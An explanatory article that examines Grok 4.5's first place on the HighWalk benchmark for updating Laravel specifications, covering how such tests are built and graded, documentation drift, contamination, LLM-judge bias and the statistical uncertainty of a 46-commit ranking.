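# Grok 4.5's first place on the HighWalk Benchmark for updating technical specifications

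## The result, the model and the task

Grok 4.5 is a large language model that the American company xAI released on 8 July 2026. That month it took first place on the HighWalk Benchmark, which tests whether an AI model can update technical specifications from 46 Laravel commits.

Updating technical specifications is an ordinary job in software. When a change to a program's code leaves its documentation wrong in a few places, somebody has to find and correct the errors, though often nobody does. HighWalk tested AI models on this job using 46 changes to code connected with Laravel, a framework for building web applications.

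SpaceXAI does not cite the ranking in its own case for Grok 4.5. The launch announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), does not mention HighWalk, and the benchmark is not among the 35 evaluations listed in the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), a longer document of test results that followed on 14 July.

### The model and its makers

The software engineer Addy Osmani explains in *Notes on Grok 4.5* that the model's maker, xAI, became part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and took the name SpaceXAI. In the model card, the company describes SpaceXAI as a trading name of XAI LLC and treats the two names as interchangeable.

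SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 together with Cursor, the company behind a code editor of the same name. The editor is built around AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop, reading files, running commands and looking at the result before choosing the next step. SpaceX had already exercised an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) reported that the deal was expected to close in the third quarter of the year, but some launch-day reports treated it as complete.

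SpaceXAI built the model, which accepts text and images, mainly for professional work. Axios, in *Scoop*, noted on release day that the company was pitching it more as a coding and agent tool than as a consumer chatbot. The model card lists coding, engineering, design and professional workflows as its purposes, and SpaceXAI advises against letting it make high-stakes decisions alone in fields such as medicine, law or finance. Updating a specification combines two of the intended uses, since the model has to understand code and then write careful professional prose.

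SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 in the usual sequence. It first pretrained the model to predict text, using public data, data it had generated itself and data it had secured the rights to. This data ends in January 2026. The company then trained the model further on example answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. According to SpaceXAI, the reinforcement learning covered hundreds of thousands of tasks, most of them multi-step software engineering or other technical work, and ran on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips.

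Cursor contributed data on how people and agents program. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes trillions of tokens (fragments of text, each about three quarters of an English word on average) recording users' interactions with codebases and software tools. SpaceXAI's model card more modestly describes "supplemental training" on anonymized workflow data. The data probably includes many cases of developers correcting a document after changing the code it describes, which would be close to the HighWalk task, but neither company says how many.

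Grok 4.5's training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's own codebase, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's in-house test. Cursor could not tell how large the advantage was and left that test out of its launch results. Contamination, the presence of test material or answers in a model's training data, can affect any benchmark result. Laravel's code and documentation are public, so anything its developers published before the January 2026 cutoff could have been in the training data too.

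### Context window and price

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at one time. Grok 4.5's holds 500,000 tokens, or very roughly 375,000 words of English. In a specification task, the document, the code change and any surrounding files must all fit in this window.

SpaceXAI's developer page for the model, *Grok 4.5*, lists prices of $2 per million input tokens (what the user sends) and $6 per million output tokens (what the model writes). Requests above 200,000 tokens have higher rates, which Osmani gives as $4 and $12. Cursor also offers a faster variant. Axios gave prices for two rival models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna, for comparison.

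| Dollars per million tokens | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, up to 200,000 tokens | 2 | 6 |
| Grok 4.5, longer requests | 4 | 12 |
| Grok 4.5, fast variant in Cursor | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 25 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 1 | 6 |

Once a prompt reaches 200,000 tokens, the higher rate applies to every token in the request, not only the excess, according to the model's listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. A prompt of 190,000 tokens with an answer of 5,000 therefore costs 41 cents, while a prompt of 210,000 tokens with an answer of the same length costs 90 cents. Anyone who runs the model over a long series of commits has a reason to send it only the relevant files instead of the whole code base. Input that the service has already processed and stored is discounted to $0.30 per million tokens, which makes it less expensive to send the same long specification repeatedly.

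At launch, Grok 4.5 was available in Cursor, in SpaceXAI's coding agent Grok Build and through SpaceXAI's API, but not in the European Union. GitHub (2026) began adding it to Copilot, its coding assistant, on 28 July. SpaceXAI has since released Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7, so the model that placed first on HighWalk is two releases behind the company's current one. Cursor now presents Grok 4.7 on the page where it introduced Grok 4.5.

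### Commits, diffs and specifications

A commit is a recorded set of changes to a code base, with a message describing them. For example, the developers of an online shop might decide, for security, that the password reset links it emails to customers should expire sooner. One of them would then change a single number in a settings file and record the edit as a commit with the message "Shorten password reset expiry".

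The diff is the line-by-line record of what the commit removed and added. Here it would contain little more than this:

```
-    'expire' => 60,
+    'expire' => 30,
```

The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign marks the new one. Real diffs often run to hundreds of lines across many files, and most of those lines may have no effect that a document would mention.

Laravel is a widely used open-source framework for the programming language PHP. A framework supplies the parts that most web applications need, such as logins, database access and form handling, so that developers write only the code specific to their own application. The two lines above follow Laravel's format for password settings but don't include a unit, so a reader has to know that Laravel counts this setting in minutes.

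The framework also prescribes where files go. Laravel's *AI Assisted Development*, a chapter of the official documentation, argues that these conventions suit AI agents because an agent can predict where each kind of file belongs and how it will be named. The chapter is partly promotional, but its point also applies to reading diffs. A new file in the folder for migrations, which are scripts that alter the database, is already a sign that a description of the stored data may need correcting.

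A technical specification, or spec, is a document stating what a piece of software does or must do, in enough detail to build or check it. The shop's spec might contain these sentences, some pages apart:

- A password reset link expires after 60 minutes.
- Customers who open the link within the hour can choose a new password.
- A customer must wait 60 seconds before requesting another link.

The commit made the first two sentences false. A search for the number 60 would find the first but not the second, which contains no number. A model that corrects only the first has made a missed update, which means it left a statement in the document that the commit made false. The third sentence is still true, because the waiting time is a separate setting that the commit did not change. A model that changed every 60 to 30 would make a false edit, which is a change that makes a true statement false.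 A model needs to avoid both errors, but guarding against one tends to make the other more likely. For example, a model that rewrites freely will miss fewer updates but make more false edits.

### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models. The Laravel team has one, unrelated to HighWalk, that measures how well agents work with Laravel Boost, a package that gives them information about a Laravel application. The developer pushpak1300 writes on Laravel's website that before the benchmark existed, the team could not tell whether a new tool or a revised guideline helped agents. The team tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and recorded test results, tokens, tool calls, time and cost for each.

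The measures used in such a benchmark can change as models improve. In a later post on the same site, Laravel proposed looking beyond whether the code passes, which was increasingly taken for granted, and comparing how many tokens each model uses to write correct code and how closely that code follows Laravel's conventions. The same models can rank differently on each measure.

A benchmark score describes a model together with its harness, the software that supplies files, tools and instructions and runs the model's actions. For a spec update, a simple harness might paste the diff and the document into one prompt and save the reply. A more elaborate one could give the model the whole code base and let it search, open files and check its work. SpaceXAI's model card includes a test that the company ran in its own harness, Grok Build, and another that the firm Datacurve ran in a different harness,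 mini-swe-agent.

It also depends on the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model computes before it answers. Grok 4.5 has three levels: low, medium and high, which is the default. SpaceXAI's *Model Capabilities* notes that users cannot switch the reasoning off. Each company names its own levels, and the labels have no common scale. The model card's charts, for example, show "Grok 4.5 (high)" alongside "Opus 4.8 (max)" and "GPT-5.5 (xhigh)".

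An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output. Code often needs no judge, because a program can run it and check the result. Prose is harder to check automatically, because correct answers can be worded differently. If the reference answer for the shop's spec reads "expires after 30 minutes" and a model writes "lapses after half an hour", comparing the two strings would mark a correct answer wrong. A judge model can read the diff and the new sentence and decide whether they agree, though it can also misread them. Grading by models is common in both training and testing. SpaceXAI used it alongside automated checks in Grok 4.5's reinforcement learning.

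### Documentation drift

When developers change the code without updating the documents, the documents become inaccurate. This is called documentation drift, and it builds up because a false sentence causes no visible failure. Customers complain within minutes if the shop's developers break the login page, but the shop runs exactly as before if the spec still gives the old expiry time.

Where a team keeps its documents affects how well they stay up to date. CorvidLabs, which makes SpecSync, a tool that checks specs against code, considers the decay of wikis inevitable because they have no connection to the source code. It finds a similar weakness in the records that teams write to explain design decisions, since nobody checks them against the code afterwards. CorvidLabs has an interest in promoting its tool, but its explanation is plausible. Automatic checks also have limits. A program can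 easily confirm that a function named in a spec still exists, but someone or something usually has to read the spec to tell whether it still describes the function correctly.

Drift wastes people's time and makes them trust the document less. A new developer builds on a rule that no longer holds, or a support worker gives a customer the wrong deadline. After a few such experiences, colleagues stop consulting the document and ask each other or read the code instead. An experienced developer may notice that a page looks old and check it before relying on it.

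A coding agent may treat the same page as an instruction. With Laravel Boost, for example, developers can put files on their architecture, coding standards and special terms into a folder named `.ai/guidelines`, and the installer adds them to the material that agents receive when they work on the project. Agents then do not have to relearn the project on every run, but they also receive any guidelines that are outdated.

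An outdated spec can also lead to wrong code. Suppose the shop's spec still gives 60 minutes, and a developer asks an agent to bring the code into line with the spec. The agent follows its instructions correctly and sets the expiry back to 60, which undoes the security decision. An agent that also read the commit history might notice that the change was deliberate, but it would use more tokens and take more time.

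Agents can also have outdated knowledge. Laravel says they commonly suggest methods or syntax from older versions of the framework. Boost addresses this with a searchable store of more than 17,000 pieces of documentation, filtered to the versions a project has installed. This works for the framework because the store already holds documentation for each version. But a company's own spec stays current only if the company's developers update it, and they would have to reread it after every commit.

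## How a test of updating specifications from commits works

Web and news searches for HighWalk by name find no page about it, though they do not cover posts on the social network X. It is therefore unknown who runs the benchmark, what the operator sells, where the 46 commits come from, what prompt, harness and grading method it uses, which other models it tested, and what the scores and costs were. Better documented benchmarks show that each of these details could change what first place means.

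### What the missing details could change

A benchmark named after a framework does not necessarily use the framework's own code. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested eight models three times on each of 21 programming tasks, all of which concerned Writebook, an application built with Rails. Rails is a Ruby framework that does much the same job as Laravel does for PHP.

Whether HighWalk's commits come from Laravel itself or from an application built with it would affect what the models had to describe. Commits to Laravel would mostly change what developers can do with the framework, such as which settings a function accepts, while commits to an application would more often change rules for its users, such as how long a reset link lasts. Contamination is also a greater concern with the framework than with a company's own application, whose code may never have been public.

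First place also depends on which measure the operator ranks by. In the Rails benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate model, solving 58 of its 63 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna solved only 73%, but it was the fastest, and all 63 of its runs cost 91 cents in total. A leaderboard sorted by price would put Luna first. The ranking also depends on which models are included. Four days after their first report, Kryukov and Petrov added four more, including Grok 4.6. They also uploaded every command, diff and verdict from the first two rounds, so anyone can check the grades.

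A benchmark's operator may have a product to promote. Falconer, which sells software for maintaining company documents, publishes a benchmark in which its own product beats four rivals. Falconer won 93% of the decisive verdicts against Atlassian's Rovo but 54% against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The tests compared how well the products answered questions from documents and code, not how well they updated documents. A company that designs a test and enters it can choose questions that suit its product, though the results may well be accurate.

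In a July 2026 article comparing four new models, Falconer recommends Grok 4.5 as the best value for documentation based on code, because of its price and its training with Cursor. Neither is a measurement of how well the model updates documents. The same article names Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Pro as the models developers cite most for accurate documentation.

### From diff to corrected spec

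Several companies sell or publish tools for this task. Most start from a pull request, which is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the main version of the code. JetBrains' *Update docs* provides a ready-made workflow for Junie, the company's coding agent. When a team merges a pull request, Junie analyzes the changes, looks for outdated documents and opens a second pull request with any corrections. Falconer's product, described in *Update docs when code changes*, also runs after a merge and messages each document's owner with a proposed edit to accept, review or reject.

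In either case, the model has to read the diff, work out what behavior changed, find every affected passage and rewrite it, and leave the rest of the document alone. A constructed example shows how each step can go wrong. Suppose that the online shop lets visitors try to log in five times a minute, and its developers want to slow down attackers who guess passwords. One of them records a commit with the message "Tighten login limit" and this diff:

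```
-    return Limit::perMinute(5)->by($throttleKey);
+    return Limit::perMinutes(15, 5)->by($throttleKey);
```

Visitors now have five attempts in 15 minutes. The shop's spec contains 20 statements, including these four:

1. A visitor can try to log in five times per minute.
2. A visitor who reaches the login limit can try again within a minute.
3. A locked-out customer can always log in again before the shop releases their basket, which it holds for ten minutes.
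4. A visitor can send the contact form five times per minute.

The commit makes the first three false. The fourth is still true, because the contact form has a separate limit.

A diff usually includes only a few unchanged lines around each edit. Here, `$throttleKey` determines whose attempts the shop counts together, but its definition is outside the diff. A model that receives only the diff cannot tell whether the limit applies to an email address, an internet connection or a combination of the two. If it guesses "per account", it may add a new error. In a larger commit, the one line that matters could be among hundreds of lines of reformatted code.

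**Working out what changed.** Laravel's `perMinutes` takes the number of minutes first and the number of attempts second. A model that assumes the opposite order would conclude that visitors have 15 attempts in five minutes. It would then write false figures into the first two statements. It would also leave the third unchanged, because a lockout of at most five minutes would end before the shop releases the basket. Other commits reorganize the code without changing the program's behavior. The correct response is then to edit nothing, which may be difficult for a model instructed to update the spec.

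The reason for a change can be harder to recover than the change itself. *living documentation for ai agents*, a guide from the software project Plannotator, advises developers to update documents in the same change as the code. An agent that writes a long account afterwards may have to reconstruct the developers' intentions from old plans, incomplete chat records and code that it never ran. A model tested on finished commits has the same difficulty, unless the operator also supplies the discussion that led to each commit.

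The model has to find every affected passage. A search for "per minute" finds the first and fourth statements but misses the second and third. To find the third, the model has to notice that a lockout can now last up to 15 minutes, while the shop holds a basket for only 10.

Some tools narrow the search by linking each document to a source file. Lumiio's *CascadeDocs*, which generates documentation for Laravel applications, writes the file's location and a commit identifier at the top of each document. Its update command compares that identifier with the current state of the file and regenerates only the documents whose files have changed. This saves time and money, and it works well when each document describes one file. But the sentence about baskets probably belongs with the checkout code, which this commit did not touch, so such a tool would skip it.

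Generating documents directly from the code would not help much either. CorvidLabs points out that such documents are accurate by definition but leave out design decisions, rules that must always hold and relationships between parts of the program. The sentence about baskets describes such a relationship.

A model can introduce a new mistake while correcting a specification. For example, Laravel starts the 15-minute clock for a login limit at the first attempt, so a visitor who uses all five attempts over ten minutes has to wait only five more. The specification can therefore say that a visitor who reaches the limit "can try again within 15 minutes", but not that the visitor "must wait 15 minutes". The model may also add a plausible reason that neither the diff nor the commit message supports.

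The third statement has no single correct replacement. The model could write that a locked-out customer may lose their basket, or it could point out that the commit seems to have caused a problem for customers. Which is better depends on whether the spec describes what the software does or sets out what it must do. Software Mansion's *Spec-Driven Development*, a guide to working with coding agents, includes a sample spec, apparently for an adjustable desk, with the requirement that load capacity "MUST be larger than 50 kg". If a new version of the desk could carry only 40 kg, changing the number in the spec would hide a fault in the product. A test of updating specs normally treats the code as correct, so a model that questions the commit may get no credit.

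**Leaving the rest alone.** A model can make a true statement false by applying a correction too widely, for example by giving the contact form the new 15-minute limit. It may also reword sentences that were already correct. Somebody then has to check each one against the code again, even if it is still true.

How much text a model should leave unchanged depends on the task. When Ubuntu's server documentation team compared models, it first asked them to change British spellings to American ones in documents that mixed the two, sometimes within a paragraph. That task required edits across the whole documentation set, whereas a spec update should leave most of the text unchanged.

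### Counting missed updates and false edits

Suppose a model corrects the first two of the shop's statements, overlooks the one about baskets and wrongly changes the one about the contact form. That counts as one missed update and one false edit.

Precision is the share of the model's edits that were correct. The model made three edits, two of them correct, so its precision is 2/3. Recall is the share of the necessary corrections that the model made. It made two of the three corrections the commit required, so its recall is also 2/3. An edit that replaces one false statement with another would lower both figures.

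A grader could instead measure how much of the finished spec is true. Two of the 20 statements are now false, the one about baskets and the one about the contact form, so the spec is 90% true. That is much higher than 2/3, but the spec would have been 85% true if the model had done nothing. In a spec of 200 statements, the same work would raise the share from 98.5% to 99%. Scoring the whole document inflates every model's score, because most of the credit is for statements that didn't need to change.

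The choice of measure can also change the ranking. The table compares the model in the example with three others that respond differently to the same commit. The F1 score, a common way to combine precision and recall, is twice their product divided by their sum. It is low if either is low.

| Response to the commit | Precision | Recall | F1 | Spec true afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects 2, damages 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 90% |
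| Corrects 1, damages none | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 90% |
| Corrects 3, damages 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 85% |
| Edits nothing | undefined | 0 | 0 | 85% |

The model that corrects three statements and makes three true ones false gets the same F1 score as the one in the example, although it leaves the spec with as many false statements as before. The cautious model that makes a single correct edit gets a lower F1 score but leaves the spec more accurate.

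None of these measures accounts for how much harm an error does. The missed sentence about baskets would have been wrong without the model too, and a reader who notices that nobody has edited it for a year may check it. The sentence about the contact form was right until the model changed it, and it now has a recent edit date. The false edit may therefore be worse for a team that relies on those dates, but a missed sentence about a security rule could easily matter more.

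Two kinds of commit do not fit this scheme. A commit that adds a feature may leave the spec incomplete without making any statement in it false, so a grader has to count omissions separately. A commit that requires no edits leaves recall undefined, since there is nothing to correct. An operator could give full marks for leaving the spec unchanged, but the score would then depend heavily on the share of commits that require no edits. If 20 of 46 commits required none and the operator marked each commit right or wrong, a program that always returned the old spec would score 43%.

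### Ways of grading

Laravel reports that, with the help of Laravel Boost, the leading models now score at or near 100% on the 17 coding tasks in its own benchmark. That benchmark uses tests to grade code, but a spec has to be graded another way.

The simplest way to grade an answer is to compare it with a reference text. In *Single file added*, a test in the software company GitKraken's GitBench collection, a file called hello.txt is created and the model has to write a commit message of at most 50 characters. The expected answer is "Add hello.txt with greeting message", and an exact comparison would fail any other wording. Software can instead measure how similar two texts are, but in a spec update the old document is already very similar to the corrected one, so even an unchanged document would score high. The reference may also be wrong. If it comes from the developers' own edit, it lacks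 corrections to any passage they overlooked, and a model that makes those corrections loses marks.

A checklist avoids the problem of wording. For the shop's commit, it would list the three statements that must change, the facts each new version must contain, and the 17 statements that must stay true. Someone who understands the code well enough to notice the basket has to prepare a list for every commit. Checklists can also cover broader qualities. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* (2026), a blogger's test in which models build a chat application, scores each project on eight aspects, for a total of up to 100. The blogger reads everything by hand, and an independent judge then scores each project again without knowing which model wrote it.

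An LLM judge needs less preparation and can give a verdict in seconds. However, it has to find every false statement, which is the same task the tested model had. A judge that doesn't connect the lockout with the basket would approve a spec that still contains the error. Giving the judge a checklist reduces this risk, though judges also have biases. An operator can also have a judge rank two specs, but the better one may still be poor.

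A test can also give a second model only the updated spec and ask it questions with known answers, such as how many login attempts a visitor gets in 15 minutes. The spec's wording then hardly matters, but this method can detect errors only in the statements the questions cover.

Human reviewers can judge the hard cases, such as whether the model should have rewritten the basket sentence or raised an objection. Most teams also rely on them to decide whether to accept an agent's edits. In *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?*, Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues (2026) compared documentation pull requests by agents and by people, and they argue that the way developers review and intervene affects how risky it is to delegate documentation work. Part of the risk is that a pull request displays the sentences the model changed, not the ones it should have changed. A reviewer can see the mistake about the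 contact form, but the sentence about baskets does not appear, so someone who reads only the proposed edits will probably accept them without knowing that one is missing.

### Separate commits or a running sequence

A test with 46 commits can treat them as 46 separate tasks. The model receives a correct spec and one commit each time, so its mistakes do not carry over to the next task. The test can also run the commits in sequence, so that the model updates the spec for the first commit and must then start from its own result for the second.

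The same model can get very different results in the two designs. Suppose it has a 10% chance of leaving an error at each commit, independently of the others. If the commits are separate tasks, the model handles about 41 of the 46 without error on average and scores about 90%. If they form a running sequence and nobody repairs the errors, an average of 4.6 commits leave an error in the final spec. The chance that the final spec has no errors is 0.9^46, or about 0.8%. That chance falls below one half after seven commits. To have an even chance of finishing all 46 with an error-free spec, the model would need an error rate of about 1.5% per commit.

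In a real sequence, the errors would not be independent. If the shop's developers later changed the contact form's limit, the model would probably remove its earlier mistake when it rewrote that statement. But it might also copy the mistake into a new section on spam. The final number of errors could therefore be higher or lower than the number calculated here.

Separate tasks take more work to prepare because the operator needs a correct spec of the project as it stood before each commit. The project's own history may not contain one, since developers often leave errors in their documents. A running sequence needs only one correct spec, at the start, but the operator should save every version because the final document alone does not show which commit caused an error.

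A third design combines all 46 commits into one large diff and asks for a single update. This removes some of the work, because changes that cancel out disappear. If one commit tightened the login limit and a later one restored it, the combined diff would contain neither change. In a running sequence, the model would have to edit the same statements twice and restore their original meaning. A company that wants an agent to maintain a spec for months would learn most from the running sequence, because its agent would also have to work with its own earlier text.

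## What a ranking from 46 commits can show

HighWalk's scores are unknown, but the number of commits limits how precisely they can measure a model. If the operator treats the 46 commits as separate tasks and marks each update as a pass or a fail, one commit is worth 2.2 percentage points. A model that passes 37 commits would score 80.4%, and one that passes 38 would score 82.6%.

### Sampling error

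Most people use a benchmark to judge how a model will do on other tasks of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. The model's true success rate is the share of that pool it would pass. Its benchmark score can be higher or lower than this rate, just as a student can be lucky or unlucky with the questions in an exam.

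The standard error measures how far a score typically lies from the true success rate. For pass-or-fail marks it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true success rate and n is the number of tasks. With 46 commits and a true rate of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 46), or 5.9 percentage points. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, or about 12 points either way, so the same model could score 70% on one set of 46 commits and 90% on another.

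This formula is unreliable for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small benchmarks with known success rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The problem is clearest with a perfect score, where p(1 − p) is zero and the formula therefore gives no uncertainty at all. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 92% to 100% for a model that passes all 46 commits and from 67% to 89% for one that passes 37.

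The score is even less certain if some commits are related. A model that misunderstands a feature will probably fail every commit that changes it. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. If HighWalk's commits came in 23 pairs, and a model always passed or failed both commits in a pair, the standard error of its score would rise from 5.9 to 8.3 points.

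### Comparing two models on the same commits

Some of this uncertainty cancels out when two models attempt the same commits. An unusually easy set raises both scores and leaves the gap between them roughly unchanged. If the two models had attempted different commits, the standard error of the gap would be 8.3 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models that answered the same questions. On many benchmarks, the standard error of the gap was close to that of a single score, which here would be about 5.9 points.

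To benefit from this, an analyst has to compare the models commit by commit. The sign test counts only the commits on which one model succeeds and the other fails. If the models were equally good, each of these commits would be like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that fair coins would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

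If Grok 4.5 alone passed six of the 46 commits and a rival alone passed two, Grok 4.5 would lead by almost nine points. Eight coin tosses split at least that unevenly in 74 of 256 equally likely outcomes, which gives a p-value of 0.29. The lead would therefore be weak evidence that Grok 4.5 was the better model.

| Only the leader passes | Only the rival passes | Lead in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
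| 5 | 0 | 10.9 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | 13.0 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 2 | 8.7 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0 | 17.4 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 6 | 13.0 | 0.24 |

Even if every commit on which the two models' results differ favors the leader, there must be at least six of them for a p-value below 0.05. The same 13-point lead is significant if those commits split six to none, but not if they split twelve to six. Readers can only tell these cases apart if the operator publishes the result for each commit, as Kryukov and Petrov did for their Rails benchmark.

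Wang's rule of thumb implies that two models with success rates near 80% would get different results on about seven of the 46 commits. The leader would have to win all seven for its lead to be statistically significant, because a six-to-one split gives a p-value of 0.125. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 17 points. Detecting a 5-point gap equally reliably would take about 500 commits.

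High scores also make models harder to rank. Even a model that passed all 46 commits would be significantly ahead only of rivals that failed at least six, scoring 87% or less. For the same reason, Laravel's own benchmark can no longer separate the leading models by correctness.

Comparing a model with more rivals also produces more false alarms. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair appeared to differ significantly. Among six real models tested on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs appeared to differ, but only three did after a correction for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With nine rivals, the threshold would be 0.0056,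 and even a result of eight commits to none would not be significant.

### Selection of the winner

The top score on a leaderboard is usually higher than the model's true rate, because the model in first place is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Among ten equally good models with independent errors, the highest score is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true rate. If all ten had a true rate of 80% and were tested on 46 commits, the winner would score about 89% on average, 9 points too high, and would lead the runner-up by about 3 points. The winner's score would be about 7 points too high with five models and 11 with twenty.

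Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on 14 public benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random sets of tasks from each benchmark, found the winner on each set and compared its score there with its score on the full benchmark. To check the method, they also chose a winner on half of the tasks and scored it on the other half. The winners' scores were off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it.

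Two of the 14 benchmarks have only 50 tasks each, about as many as HighWalk. On one, which tests customer service for an airline, Xu and colleagues lowered the leader's score from 69.0% to 65.9% and could not reliably separate the top five of the seven models. On the other, which tests whether models follow instructions, they lowered the leader's score from 86.8% to 82.9% and could not reliably separate the top 19 of the 81 models. These corrections are smaller than 9 points, probably because real models differ in ability and tend to fail the same tasks. Halving the inflation in the winner's score takes about four times as many tasks, or 184 commits for HighWalk.

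Developers can also pick their highest-scoring version of a model before a leaderboard publishes any results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies could privately test several versions on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and publish only the best result. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 Arena points. Experiments on the real site confirmed that a company could gain from this even if its versions were identical. There is no evidence that SpaceXAI did anything similar with HighWalk.

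People who report results choose among benchmarks too. If ten equally good models took 35 tests, the number on the Grok 4.5 model card, each would on average come first on three or four by luck. A single first place is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how many comparable tests the model took without coming first.

### Shared commits, partial credit and repeated runs

The estimate of 9 points assumes that each model's luck is independent. When all ten models attempt the same commits, they share some of that luck, and the shared part doesn't affect which model wins. Under Wang's rule of thumb, this reduces the winner's average excess to about 6 points.

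Partial credit usually makes scores more precise. A model that earned full marks on 28 commits and half marks on the other 18 would score 80.4%, the same as a model that passed 37 and failed nine. But its standard error would be 3.6 points instead of 5.8, because its marks vary less from commit to commit. With partial credit, an analyst would compare the average difference in marks between two models, since the sign test ignores the size of each difference.

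Repeated runs deal with another source of luck, since a model can pass a commit on one attempt and fail it on the next. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test scenarios. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on whole scores using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes real problems in public software projects. They tested 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and ran each combination ten times. The best and worst runs of each combination were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Scores still varied at temperature zero, which in theory makes a model give the same output every time. The variation would be about three times as large on 46 similar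 tasks.

Averaging several runs reduces the variation between runs, but not the variation due to the choice of commits. Under a statistical model that Wang found to fit many benchmarks, each contributes about half of the variance in a score. Averaging four runs would then lower the standard error on 46 commits from 5.9 to 4.7 points, and no number of runs could bring it below 4.2.

Repeated runs help more when the aim is to compare two models. Wang calculates how far apart two models scoring near 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must be for the difference to be statistically significant. The gap must be about 11 points if an analyst compares only overall scores from single runs. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

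### One framework and public code

These error estimates apply to other commits like those in the test. Testing more Laravel commits would measure performance on Laravel more precisely, but it would not show how a model handles a banking system written in Java. Some skills should carry over, such as the careful reading needed to notice that a longer lockout affects a sentence about shopping baskets. But knowing that Laravel's `perMinutes` takes the number of minutes first does not help with other frameworks, and a model that ranks high because of such knowledge may lose its lead on a company's in-house framework.

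The best-known coding benchmarks don't test PHP. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are in Python. SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. A PHP test therefore adds information, but we can't use these benchmarks to confirm its ranking.

Models may also remember Laravel's public code and documentation. They seem to have memorized parts of SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from public projects. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for the benchmark, compared with up to 53% for other files. OpenAI has since stopped reporting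 scores on SWE-bench Verified, as *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes, and Anthropic has excluded problems that its model showed signs of memorizing.

Choosing recent code reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *BenchChecker* (2026) applied a statistical test for memorization to 580 repositories created after three models' training cutoffs. The test flagged 68 to 82 of them, depending on the model, while about 29 would be expected by chance at the threshold used. The excess suggests that new projects often reuse older code or documentation. Commits made after Grok 4.5's training data ends in January 2026 could therefore still contain material from that data.

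Operators can test for memory directly. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), experts gave a model a task's identifier and a small part of its description, with no access to the code. They revealed the rest piece by piece and checked whether the model mentioned details it had not yet seen. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) removes the documentation from a project to separate reasoning about code from memory of documents. A specification test can't remove the document the model has to update, but the operator could alter the diff. If a real commit set a limit of 15 minutes and the altered one set 25, a model that still wrote 15 would probably be relying on memory.

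Contamination changes a ranking only if it helps some models more than others. A model with a later training cutoff may have commits in its training data that other models lack. The safest remedy is to write new tasks and keep them private, as *ExpertCrowd-SWE* did with 76 of its 100 tasks.

### Bias in LLM judges

If HighWalk uses an LLM judge, the choice of judge could also affect which model comes first. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four model families (groups of related models from one developer), namely Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. No judge assessed its own answers.

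A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how much support each family's answers received from its own judge and from the other three judges. All four families did better with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The effect remained after controlling for length and quality, and after adding human verdicts on a subset of the answers. Familiar wording may explain part of it, since text from a judge's own family was more predictable to that judge.

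The order of the answers mattered even more. When Awuni and colleagues swapped it, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases. An operator can reduce this problem by having the judges compare the answers in both orders and treating contradictory verdicts as ties.

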